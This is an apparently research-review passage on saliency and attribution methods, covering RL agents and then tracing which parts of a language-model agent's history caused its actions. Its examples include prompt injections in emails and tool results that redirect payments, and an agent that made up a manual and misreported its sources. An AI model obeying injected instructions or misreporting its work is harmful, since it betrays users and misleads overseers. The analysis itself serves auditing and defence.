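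The test also separated the value of a situation from the choice of an action. When the test started from black, SARFA was best in three of the four games at finding pixels that affected the advantage. None of the inspected SARFA maps for Ms. Pac-Man marked the displayed score, while all the other methods often did. This makes sense because the score helps predict future reward, but a player doesn't need it to choose a direction.

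### Driving, robots and Minecraft

*Interpretability in Action* (2024) gives a more favourable result for gradients in VPT, an agent that plays Minecraft from the pixels on the screen. It reports that the agent's gradient and SmoothGrad maps passed the tests with random weights and random training data. However, noisy maps would also pass these tests, as with image classifiers.

Researchers continue to use saliency maps to study how agents learn. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relies mainly on LRP, and how much an LRP map depends on the chosen output varies with the propagation rule. The paper also describes a 2021 analysis in which agents' maps became more like human gaze during training. Because a better player also reaches different parts of a game, the maps must all be computed on the same frames for such a trend to be good evidence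 that they depend on the weights.

In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (November 2026) found that a driving network's saliency map stayed partly similar to the original after all the network's weights were randomised. The network predicts a steering angle from a camera image. Their method searches for a small change to the image that shifts the prediction by a set amount, and the map shows the size of that change at each pixel. As they randomised the weights, the rank correlation with the original map fell to 0.44, then rose to 0.56 once every layer was random. They attribute the remaining similarity to the geometry of the input. For two other networks that mark the road area and lane lines, the maps after randomisation were almost uniform, so the correlation was undefined.

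One copy of the steering network was also trained to rely on a small patch in the corner of the image, whose brightness encoded the correct steering angle. Another copy saw the same kind of patch, but with uninformative brightness. The patch covered only 4.9% of the image but held about 17% of the first copy's map total, 3.5 times its share in an even map. For the other copy, the ratio was 0.7, so the method did detect which network relied on the patch. But about 83% of the first copy's map still lay elsewhere, even though changing the road hardly affected that copy's predictions. Someone who saw only this map could easily overestimate the importance of the road.

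For robots, recent work has mostly used interventions and not randomisation. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, studied π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They blurred random combinations of image regions and scored each region by the average change in the movement. They then altered the background of 1,000 recorded episodes and measured how well the change in each map tracked the change in the robot's action:

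| Map | Texture changed | Geometry changed | Patch added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring regions | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Attention weights | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Length of each region's vector | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The blurring method has an advantage here because it is also based on changes in the action. The vector lengths are a useful baseline because they contain no direct information about which movement the model chose. Their correlations were still well above zero. Zhang and colleagues also found that the model failed more often on tasks where more of the top-scoring regions lay in the background (r = −0.77). This suggests that the scores reflect something real about the model, though this correlation is the strongest of five that they obtained with different cut-offs.

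Attention maps can look plausible and still miss what affects a model's actions. In *Making Foresight Actionable* (2026), a robot model's attention maps mostly highlighted the robot's hands. But in one example, replacing parts of the model's internal representation with average values showed that the region containing a person in the background affected the action most.

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) prevented a robot model called OpenVLA from attending to the image while it produced its actions. It still completed 44% of one set of tasks, compared with 75.5% normally. The model had already combined the image with the instruction at an earlier stage, so an attention map from the action stage leaves out part of the image's influence, even when the map covers the right object. For another robot model, π0.5, the same intervention reduced success on these tasks from 98.5% to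 zero.

The failure partly reappears in policies that see images. LIME's outlines come from the screen, Noise Sensitivity depends little on the output layer, and part of the steering map remains when the network is untrained. None of these studies tested guided backpropagation, the method that fails most clearly on image classifiers. The proof by Nie and colleagues does not depend on whether the outputs stand for classes or actions, so guided backpropagation would probably reconstruct the frame for a convolutional game-playing agent too.

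### A policy that plans delivery routes

In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) tested policies that receive a table of numbers instead of an image. Each policy plans routes for delivery vehicles by choosing which of 50 customers to visit next, given their locations, demands and time windows. The policies differ in their encoder, the part of the network that represents the problem. One uses attention, and two use graph networks, which build in the connections between locations. One of the graph encoders also has a mixture-of-experts layer, which sends different inputs through different subnetworks.

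Afifi scored each location by summing the absolute gradients of its features, then perturbed the highest-scoring location and recorded how often the policy's decision changed. The sanity test divides this rate by the rate for a copy of the policy with random weights. According to Afifi, a ratio near 1 means that the attribution persists after the weights are randomized.

| Encoder | Decisions changed, trained | Decisions changed, random | Reported ratio |
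|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.47 | 0.27 | About 1.7 |
| Graph | 0.49 | 0.12 | About 4.2 |
| Graph with mixture of experts | 0.47 | 0.14 | About 3.5 |

All three encoders passed, but Afifi concludes from the lower ratio that part of the attention encoder's saliency comes from its architecture and not from learning. That may be true, but the ratio is weak evidence for it. The trained policies have nearly equal rates, so almost all of the difference comes from the random policies. A random policy still computes something, so a faithful method should find influential locations in it too, and a high rate there could mean that the method works.

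The random policies may also have given customers nearly equal probabilities, so that a tiny change was enough to alter the decision. The results for the attention encoder fit this explanation. Perturbing the top location lowered the log-probability of the chosen action by 6.18 in the trained policies but by only 0.01 in the random ones, yet the random policies' decision still changed 27% of the time.

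The test also never compares the trained policy's scores with the random policy's scores for the same routing problem. The ratio could be 1 even if the two policies marked completely different customers, or 4 even if they marked the same ones. Comparing the two rankings would show how much of the attribution stays the same without training. Afifi did compare policies trained from different random starting weights, and they agreed on the top location only about half the time. The scores therefore depend on more than the input, although the study does not establish how much they depend on conspicuous features such as an unusually large demand.

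So no study has yet shown or ruled out input reconstruction for policies that don't take images as input. The sanity figures cover only plain gradients, not the integrated gradients that Afifi also used, which multiply by the input and so could favour customers with large values. Huber and colleagues expect Noise Sensitivity's weakness to carry over to any agent that chooses from a fixed set of actions, and it should, because the algebra behind it does not require the input to be an image.

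## Explanations of what language-model agents do

A language-model agent works through a task in steps. The model reads its instructions and calls a tool, such as a web search or a payment system. A program runs the tool and adds the result to the text, which the model reads before choosing its next step. If the agent issues a refund that nobody asked for, the reason may lie dozens of steps back. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), investigators need to find out why the agent selected a tool, where the tool's arguments came from, whether its output was reliable and how the result shaped later decisions.

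Attribution methods for agents score how much each component of this history led to one action. The components are user messages, tool results, stored memories and the agent's own written thoughts. All of them are text, unlike the screens of an Atari agent, so researchers can reuse methods that attribute an answer to its context. One difficulty is that a single action contains several decisions, such as which tool to call and what values to give it. Another is that many agents run on commercial models whose weights are secret, so an outside investigator has to compute the scores with another model.

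### Revealing the history one component at a time

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, keep the agent's action fixed and show the model its history bit by bit. After each new component, they compute how likely the model would be to write that action. The score of component Cᵢ is its gain:

gᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ) − log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ₋₁)

where a is the text of the action.

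Suppose an office assistant pays £240 to account 5521. Its history consists of a user's request to pay the printer's invoice, an email that gives the amount and a new account number, and the agent's own note that the invoice is ready to pay. The probability of the action is the probability of choosing the payment tool times the probability of then filling in the right numbers:

| History shown | Chooses the payment tool | Fills in the right numbers | Whole action | Gain |
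|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | – |
| Request and email | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 9.29 |
| Request, email and note | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.855 | 0.46 |

The email gets nearly all the credit. The numbers account for 9.10 of its 9.29, because the model could not have guessed them, and the decision to pay accounts for only 0.18. The user's request is the reason the agent is paying anyone, but it gets no score because the formula starts with the second component. The gain correctly measures what made the exact text of the action likely, but it does not explain well why the agent decided to pay.

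The gain also depends on the order of the history. If a second email repeated the account number, that email's gain would be close to zero even if the model had copied the number from it.

In the next stage, Qian and colleagues score the sentences inside a high-scoring component. Let H be the history up to and including that component. A sentence s gets two scores:

Drop(s) = log p(a | H) − log p(a | H without s)

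Hold(s) = log p(a | s) − log p(a | H)

Drop is the leave-one-out score, and Hold measures how well the sentence supports the action by itself. Adding them cancels the term for the full history and leaves log p(a | s) − log p(a | H without s). For the email in the example, the calculation might look like this:

| Sentence | p without it | p from it alone | Drop | Hold | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
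| The invoice comes to £240. | 0.005 | 10⁻⁶ | 4.68 | −13.20 | −8.52 |
| Our account number is now 5521. | 0.0005 | 10⁻⁵ | 6.98 | −10.90 | −3.91 |
| Thank you for your business. | 0.54 | 10⁻⁹ | 0 | −20.11 | −20.11 |

The sentence with the account number ranks first. Hold is the riskier half of the score because it tests a sentence alone, without the request or the description of the tools, and an agent normally reads nothing like that. The probability of the action may then depend mostly on whether the sentence shares words and numbers with the action, since language models readily repeat what they have just read. So although Hold uses the model's weights, its result could be close to a count of shared words.

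### Agreement with five readers

Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight trajectories, which are complete records of an agent's run. They designed seven of the tasks and took the eighth from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct both acted as the agent and computed the scores, so the scores depended on the acting model.

In one trajectory, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring component was an earlier message in which the user said an expensive laptop had paid off, and the highest-scoring sentence was about earning back $800 from freelance work. In another trajectory, the agent couldn't find a report but wrote a training manual about it and claimed to have used other sources. The user's description of the report scored highest, which suggests that the agent made up the manual from the request.

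To measure accuracy, five people marked the sentences in each trajectory that they thought most likely to have contributed to the action. The answer key contains only the sentences that all five marked. A method scores a hit at k (Hit@k) if at least one of its top k sentences is in the key.

| Method | Hit@1 | Hit@3 | Hit@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop and Hold | 0.944 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.833 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
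| ContextCite | 0.833 | 0.944 | 0.944 |
| Gradient | 0.700 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The gradient method ran out of memory on some long trajectories, so its row covers fewer trajectories. The first column's figures are consistent with 17, 15 and 15 hits out of 18, and 7 out of 10. If those are the counts, Drop and Hold beat leave-one-out by two components.

Hits are also easy to get by chance. If a component has five sentences and two are in the key, a random ranking gets a hit with its first sentence 40% of the time, within its top three 90% of the time and within its top five always. Qian and colleagues report no random baseline. The test applies only within components that the first stage selected, so it does not check whether the gain selected the right ones.

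The more basic problem is that the five readers could not see what the model computed. They marked the sentences that would have explained the action to them, so agreement with them measures plausibility. Keeping only the sentences that all five marked makes the answer key more reliable but favours the most obvious sentences, so a method that marked whatever stood out in the text could do well.

In some of the trajectories, word matching would probably have been enough. When one agent wrongly answered "Belarus", the top sentences were a search result with "Belarusian" in its title and the label next to it. Another agent had to read out a new safe combination and meeting place, and the top lines in the file were the ones that contained them. The chair is harder for word matching because the sentence about freelance income shares few words with advice about furniture, though a person would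 still notice it at once.

### Labels for 1,351 trajectories

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*. They collected trajectories from AgentDojo and Agent3Sigma, two benchmarks that test whether agents resist attacks, and labelled one component of each trajectory as the main cause of a chosen behaviour. Language models proposed and reviewed the labels, and people did further checks. Nobody re-ran the agents to see whether the labelled component had affected the behaviour.

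The gain ranked the labelled cause first in 36.9% of trajectories. The result depended heavily on the kind of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Gain | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions, AgentDojo | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| Unsafe actions, AgentDojo | 35.1% | 60.2% |
| Unsafe actions, Agent3Sigma Stage | 31.2% | 59.7% |

The position of the cause may explain the reversal. The cause of a harmless action is often the user's request, which comes early, and the gain credits only the first mention of something. An attack often reaches the agent later, through a tool result or a new message.

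In the benchmark's Agent3Sigma Stage trajectories, the median distance between the labelled cause and the behaviour is one step, both for unsafe actions and for refusals. A rule that ignores the model and always chooses the component just before the behaviour would therefore be right at least half the time. The gain was right 31.2% of the time for the unsafe actions and 13.0% for the refusals. Leave-one-out was right 59.7% of the time for the unsafe actions, which is less impressive given how well the rule would do. Chen and colleagues argue that the causes are too varied for anyone to solve the task by position alone. That is true of the benchmark as a whole, but the comparison should still include the rule.

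### Scores computed without the agent's model

Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) note in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* that one action can have several explanations. In the invoice example, the user's request explains why the agent paid, and the email explains where the account number came from. Their method therefore takes a question as input, along with the history and the action.

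The A³Bench benchmark contains 1,396 questions about agents that ran on GPT-4.1 or Qwen3.5-9B. Each question asks which policy governed an action, where a value came from, how an earlier failure led to the action, or what led to unsafe behaviour. GPT-5.6 drafted the answers and people checked them. Two reviewers agreed on 97.2% of the answers they both checked. At least one reviewer flagged 17.6% of all the answers, always because another source was also plausible.

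The scores come from small models, called proxies, with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The calculation never uses the agent's own model. It has four steps:

1. The proxy reads the history and then a choice between the action the agent took and an alternative. For a question about the account number, the alternative is to act without committing to that number.
2. The method takes the difference between the logits of the two options and computes its gradient for every token. The token's first score, aᵢ, is the sum of the absolute values of that gradient.
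3. It multiplies aᵢ by exp(Rᵢ/τ). Rᵢ is the cosine similarity between the token's embedding and the average embedding of the main words in the question, and τ is a constant.
4. It adds up the results for all n tokens in a step of the history and divides by √n.

The difference of logits cancels anything that raises both options equally, but taking absolute values hides whether a passage counted for or against the action. The last step also still favors long passages. If every token has the same score, a 400-token tool result scores twice as high as a 100-token message.

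In the full system, three proxies rank the steps. If they agree on the top one, the system returns it. Otherwise, another small language model reads the history and picks from the proxies' top candidates. On 1,041 questions about GPT-4.1 agents, the system found the right source 64.5% of the time (95% interval 61.2% to 67.8%). Four commercial models answered the same questions by reading the history, and the best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right 60.4% of the time (57.3% to 63.6%). The two intervals overlap. Without the flagged answers, the system still led by 70.4% to 67.9%, but Sonnet was slightly ahead when the four kinds of question were weighted equally.

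Much of this accuracy doesn't come directly from the gradients. The three proxies agreed on only 38% of the questions and were right on 77% of those. For the other 62%, a model that reads the text made the final choice.

Liu and colleagues say that they trace an action to its basis in the visible history, which they distinguish from causes inside the acting model. They also warn that gradients can favour generic structure in the text over content relevant to the question, so they added the similarity term.

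### How much of the ranking is text matching

The similarity term uses only the proxy's table of embeddings, before any of its layers. It is close to a search for words like those in the question, so it matters how much of the result depends on it. Liu and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time and measured the mean reciprocal rank, which counts 1 if the right source comes first, ½ if it comes second, and so on:

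| Method | Qwen3.5-2B | Granite 3.3-2B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient for the action, summed | 0.409 | 0.477 | 0.448 |
| With division by √n | 0.370 | 0.551 | 0.572 |
| With the question's alternative action | 0.501 | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| With similarity to the question | 0.571 | 0.694 | 0.668 |

Similarity added between 0.005 and 0.070. The differences between proxies are consistent with their values of τ, which Liu and colleagues set to 0.1 for Qwen and Granite and to 1 for SmolLM. Compared with a token of similarity zero, a token with a similarity of 0.5 is therefore boosted by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, in Qwen and Granite, but by a factor of only 1.65 in SmolLM.

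This table shows what similarity adds to a ranking that already uses gradients, not how well similarity would do alone. If both signals favour the same passages, whichever is added first gets most of the credit. The gradients may themselves reflect matching words, because the prompt repeats the text of the action, and trained language models often attend to earlier copies of a repeated string.

The closest evidence comes from varying τ on a separate set of 100 questions. A very small τ lets similarity dominate, and a very large one leaves only the gradient. All three proxies did best at intermediate values, so their performance probably didn't depend on similarity alone.

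Correcting for length does not change what the gradient measures, but it lowered the score by 0.039 for Qwen and raised it by 0.124 for SmolLM. A property as simple as text length can therefore affect the score as much as the choice of what to explain.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the history and the action fixed and changed the question. The reciprocal rank of the original source fell from 0.671 to 0.355 when they asked about a different relation, such as the governing policy instead of the origin of a value. The ranking therefore depends on the question, but a text search's ranking would too, because the words of the question change. The older methods in their comparison, including leave-one-out, don't use the question, so a text search that does would have been a stronger baseline.

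The accuracy of the full system varied greatly with the kind of question:

| Question | Proxy system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Governing policy | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Effect of an earlier failure | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Origin of a value | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Cause of unsafe behaviour | 94.8% | 98.8% |

When the system misidentifies where a value came from, its errors look like those of a text search. In 73.3% of them, it picked a later mention of the right information. In one trajectory, a customer asked an agent to find a new address in the order history. The ZIP code 77242 first appeared in an order record at step 12. The agent used it to update another order at step 17, then updated the customer's account at step 18. When asked where the ZIP code in the last action came from, the system chose step 17 instead of step 12, the answer in the key.

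However, step 17 may be the more faithful answer, because the agent could have copied the code from the most recent mention. The key records where the code entered the history, not where the model read it. Changing the code at only one of the two steps and checking which version the agent writes would show which step it copied from.

The scores for unsafe behaviour may be high simply because the harmful instructions stand out to any reader. In one example from the benchmark, a file about a change of address also contains an order to send money to a stranger's account before doing anything else. A rule that looks for commands inside tool results might find this order without using gradients.

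Long histories make attribution scores harder to interpret. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, hid a secret message in irrelevant text and asked language models to repeat it. The attribution methods they tested gave a large share of the total score to the irrelevant text, and the share rose above 90% for prompts of 10,000 tokens. The ranking of tokens could still be right. A message of 50 tokens makes up 0.5% of such a prompt, so a method that gave it 5% of the total score would be giving it ten times an even share. But a reader who sees highlights spread over the whole history would not get a clear answer.

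### What success with a proxy shows

A proxy's scores depend on the history, the action, the question and the proxy's weights. Once the action is recorded, randomising every weight in the agent's own model would not change the scores. The method therefore completely fails a randomisation test with respect to the agent, as an edge detector does with respect to an image classifier.

Unlike an edge detector, which is not trained, the proxy has learned to use language. If an email contains the only copy of an account number, any competent model has to take the number from there, so the proxy and the agent will depend on the same sentence. In support of this, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel found high correlations between the leave-one-out scores of small and large Llama models. A proxy's explanation of an agent can therefore be correct even though the proxy has no access to the agent.

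A proxy can also provide useful information about individual tool calls. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) used a second model's probabilities to judge the calls of agents whose own probabilities were hidden. Sending the least trustworthy half of the calls to a person raised the accuracy of the rest by 5 to 30 percentage points. But recognising a wrong account number requires knowing only the right number, not why the agent wrote the wrong one.

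A proxy is least certain to share an agent's dependencies when the agent does something unusual. Suppose two assistants read the same history, and both pay the invoice. One pays because the user asked, and would have paid without the email's reassuring tone. The other has a learned tendency to obey any confident email. A proxy gives both agents the same scores because it receives the same text in both cases. The scores therefore don't show why each agent paid, which an investigator would want to know.

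One result suggests that the answer key doesn't measure this kind of difference either. On the trajectories from Qwen3.5-9B, Liu and colleagues could compare the proxies with the acting model. Two Granite models predicted the agent's actions much less well than the agent's own model did, yet their gradients ranked the labelled sources better. If the key recorded what the agent's model had used, we would expect that model's gradients to do better. Those gradients may be noisier, or the key may list the sources a careful reader would choose. In Srinivas and Fleuret's ablation test on images, gradients from other networks also beat the network's own.

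Liu and colleagues also tried their method on Who&When, a collection of failed agent runs in which people had marked the decisive error. On runs by automatically built teams of agents, it found the exact step 23.8% of the time, against 19.1% for random guessing. On runs by hand-built teams, the figures were 15.5% and 4.2%. The method did better than random guessing on both, but only by a small margin on the automatically built teams.

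### Tests that would settle the matter

Four experiments could show whether such scores follow the surface of the text, what any trained model would use, or what the particular agent used:

| Experiment | Result if the scores mostly follow surface features | Result if they follow what the agent used |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the proxy with an untrained copy | Rankings hardly change | Rankings change greatly |
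| Rank steps by similarity to the question alone | Accuracy stays about the same | Accuracy falls |
| Compare two agents that respond differently to one history | Scores follow shared words in both | Scores match each agent's own dependencies |
| Edit a high-scoring step and re-run the agent | No more effect than editing another conspicuous step | More effect than editing another conspicuous step |

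Liu and colleagues don't report results for an untrained proxy or for a ranking by similarity alone, though both would take little work. The similarity ranking only requires setting every gradient score aᵢ to 1. An untrained proxy would also show how much the length of a step affects its rank. If the untrained proxy's gradients were about the same size for every token, the method would rank the steps by length.

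These two experiments can rule out a simple echo of the text, but only the experiments that involve the agent itself can show that a proxy's explanation applies to that agent. A³Bench has trajectories from two acting models, but the method's scores for one were not tested against the other's behaviour on the same history.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that restores an agent's state at any step, changes something and lets the agent continue. It can resample or replace the action, replace a tool result, edit the history or switch to another model. Comparing two agents on the same history requires the last option.

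Because agents choose their actions partly at random, one rerun is weak evidence. Suppose an agent decides at step 3 whether to issue a wrongful refund, does so half the time, and did so in the recorded run. Resampling an irrelevant choice at step 1 also resamples step 3, so the refund disappears in half of the reruns and step 1 looks important. Resampling step 4, the polite confirmation, doesn't affect the refund. Shah's rule is to choose the latest step with a clear effect, which is step 3. This identifies the step where the agent committed to the refund. Finding out what in the history led it to do so would then require editing what it had read.

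Shah checked the software on artificial cases with a known cause. In one, a failure happened only if two steps both went wrong, and the method gave those steps credit of 0.44 and 0.45 and a third step about zero. These cases show that the calculation works, but none involves a language model whose real reasons are in question. *CausalFlow* (2026) similarly replaces one step of a failed run and re-executes everything after it to find changes that turn failure into success.

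*TrajEvolve* (2026) removes a step from an agent's recorded run and repeats the remaining actions. In one household task from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, it found that six of the ten steps were necessary. This result shows that the agent can't clean an object without picking it up first, but not why it chose to clean the object, because the agent makes no new decisions during the replay.

Zhang (2026) makes the most careful comparison between step scores and reruns in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, but the paper examines how much each action contributed to finishing a task, not what led to the action. Zhang returned an ALFWorld agent to 172 points in its past runs, made it take either the recorded action or one of four others, and let it continue. Zhang repeated this 16 times per action in each of two independent sets, for a total of 27,520 runs.

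Even the reruns were an imperfect reference. The effects measured in the two sets had an ordinary correlation of 0.736, but their rankings had a correlation of only 0.330. Many effects were too small to rank reliably, and only three of the 172 were clearly different from zero when considered individually.

Zhang also compared two kinds of score with the effects measured in earlier reruns, which used three runs per action. Scores based on the likelihood of each action, computed with knowledge of how the run ended, had a median rank correlation of 0.019 with the measured effects, which is indistinguishable from zero. Scores from a language model acting as a judge had a median correlation of 0.114, which is small but detectable. Noise in the reruns probably lowered both figures.

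Unlike most work on agent attribution, the study included a randomly chosen step as a baseline. In 30 failed runs, Zhang changed the action at the step selected by the likelihood score. This raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points compared with repeating the original action at that step, but by only 3.3 points (interval −2.1 to 13.3) compared with changing the action at a random step. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from trying a better action, regardless of the step.

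Prompts that differ in a single word would allow a cleaner test of attribution. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) uses pairs of agent prompts in which only the verb of the request changes. The other several hundred tokens, which contain the instructions, the tool descriptions and the rest of the task, stay the same. If the model calls a tool for one version but not the other, the verb must be responsible. The study uses the pairs to look for the decision inside the model and does not test attribution methods on them. A method that explains the difference between the two decisions should give the verb a high score, while one that favors conspicuous text would be more likely to mark the long tool descriptions.
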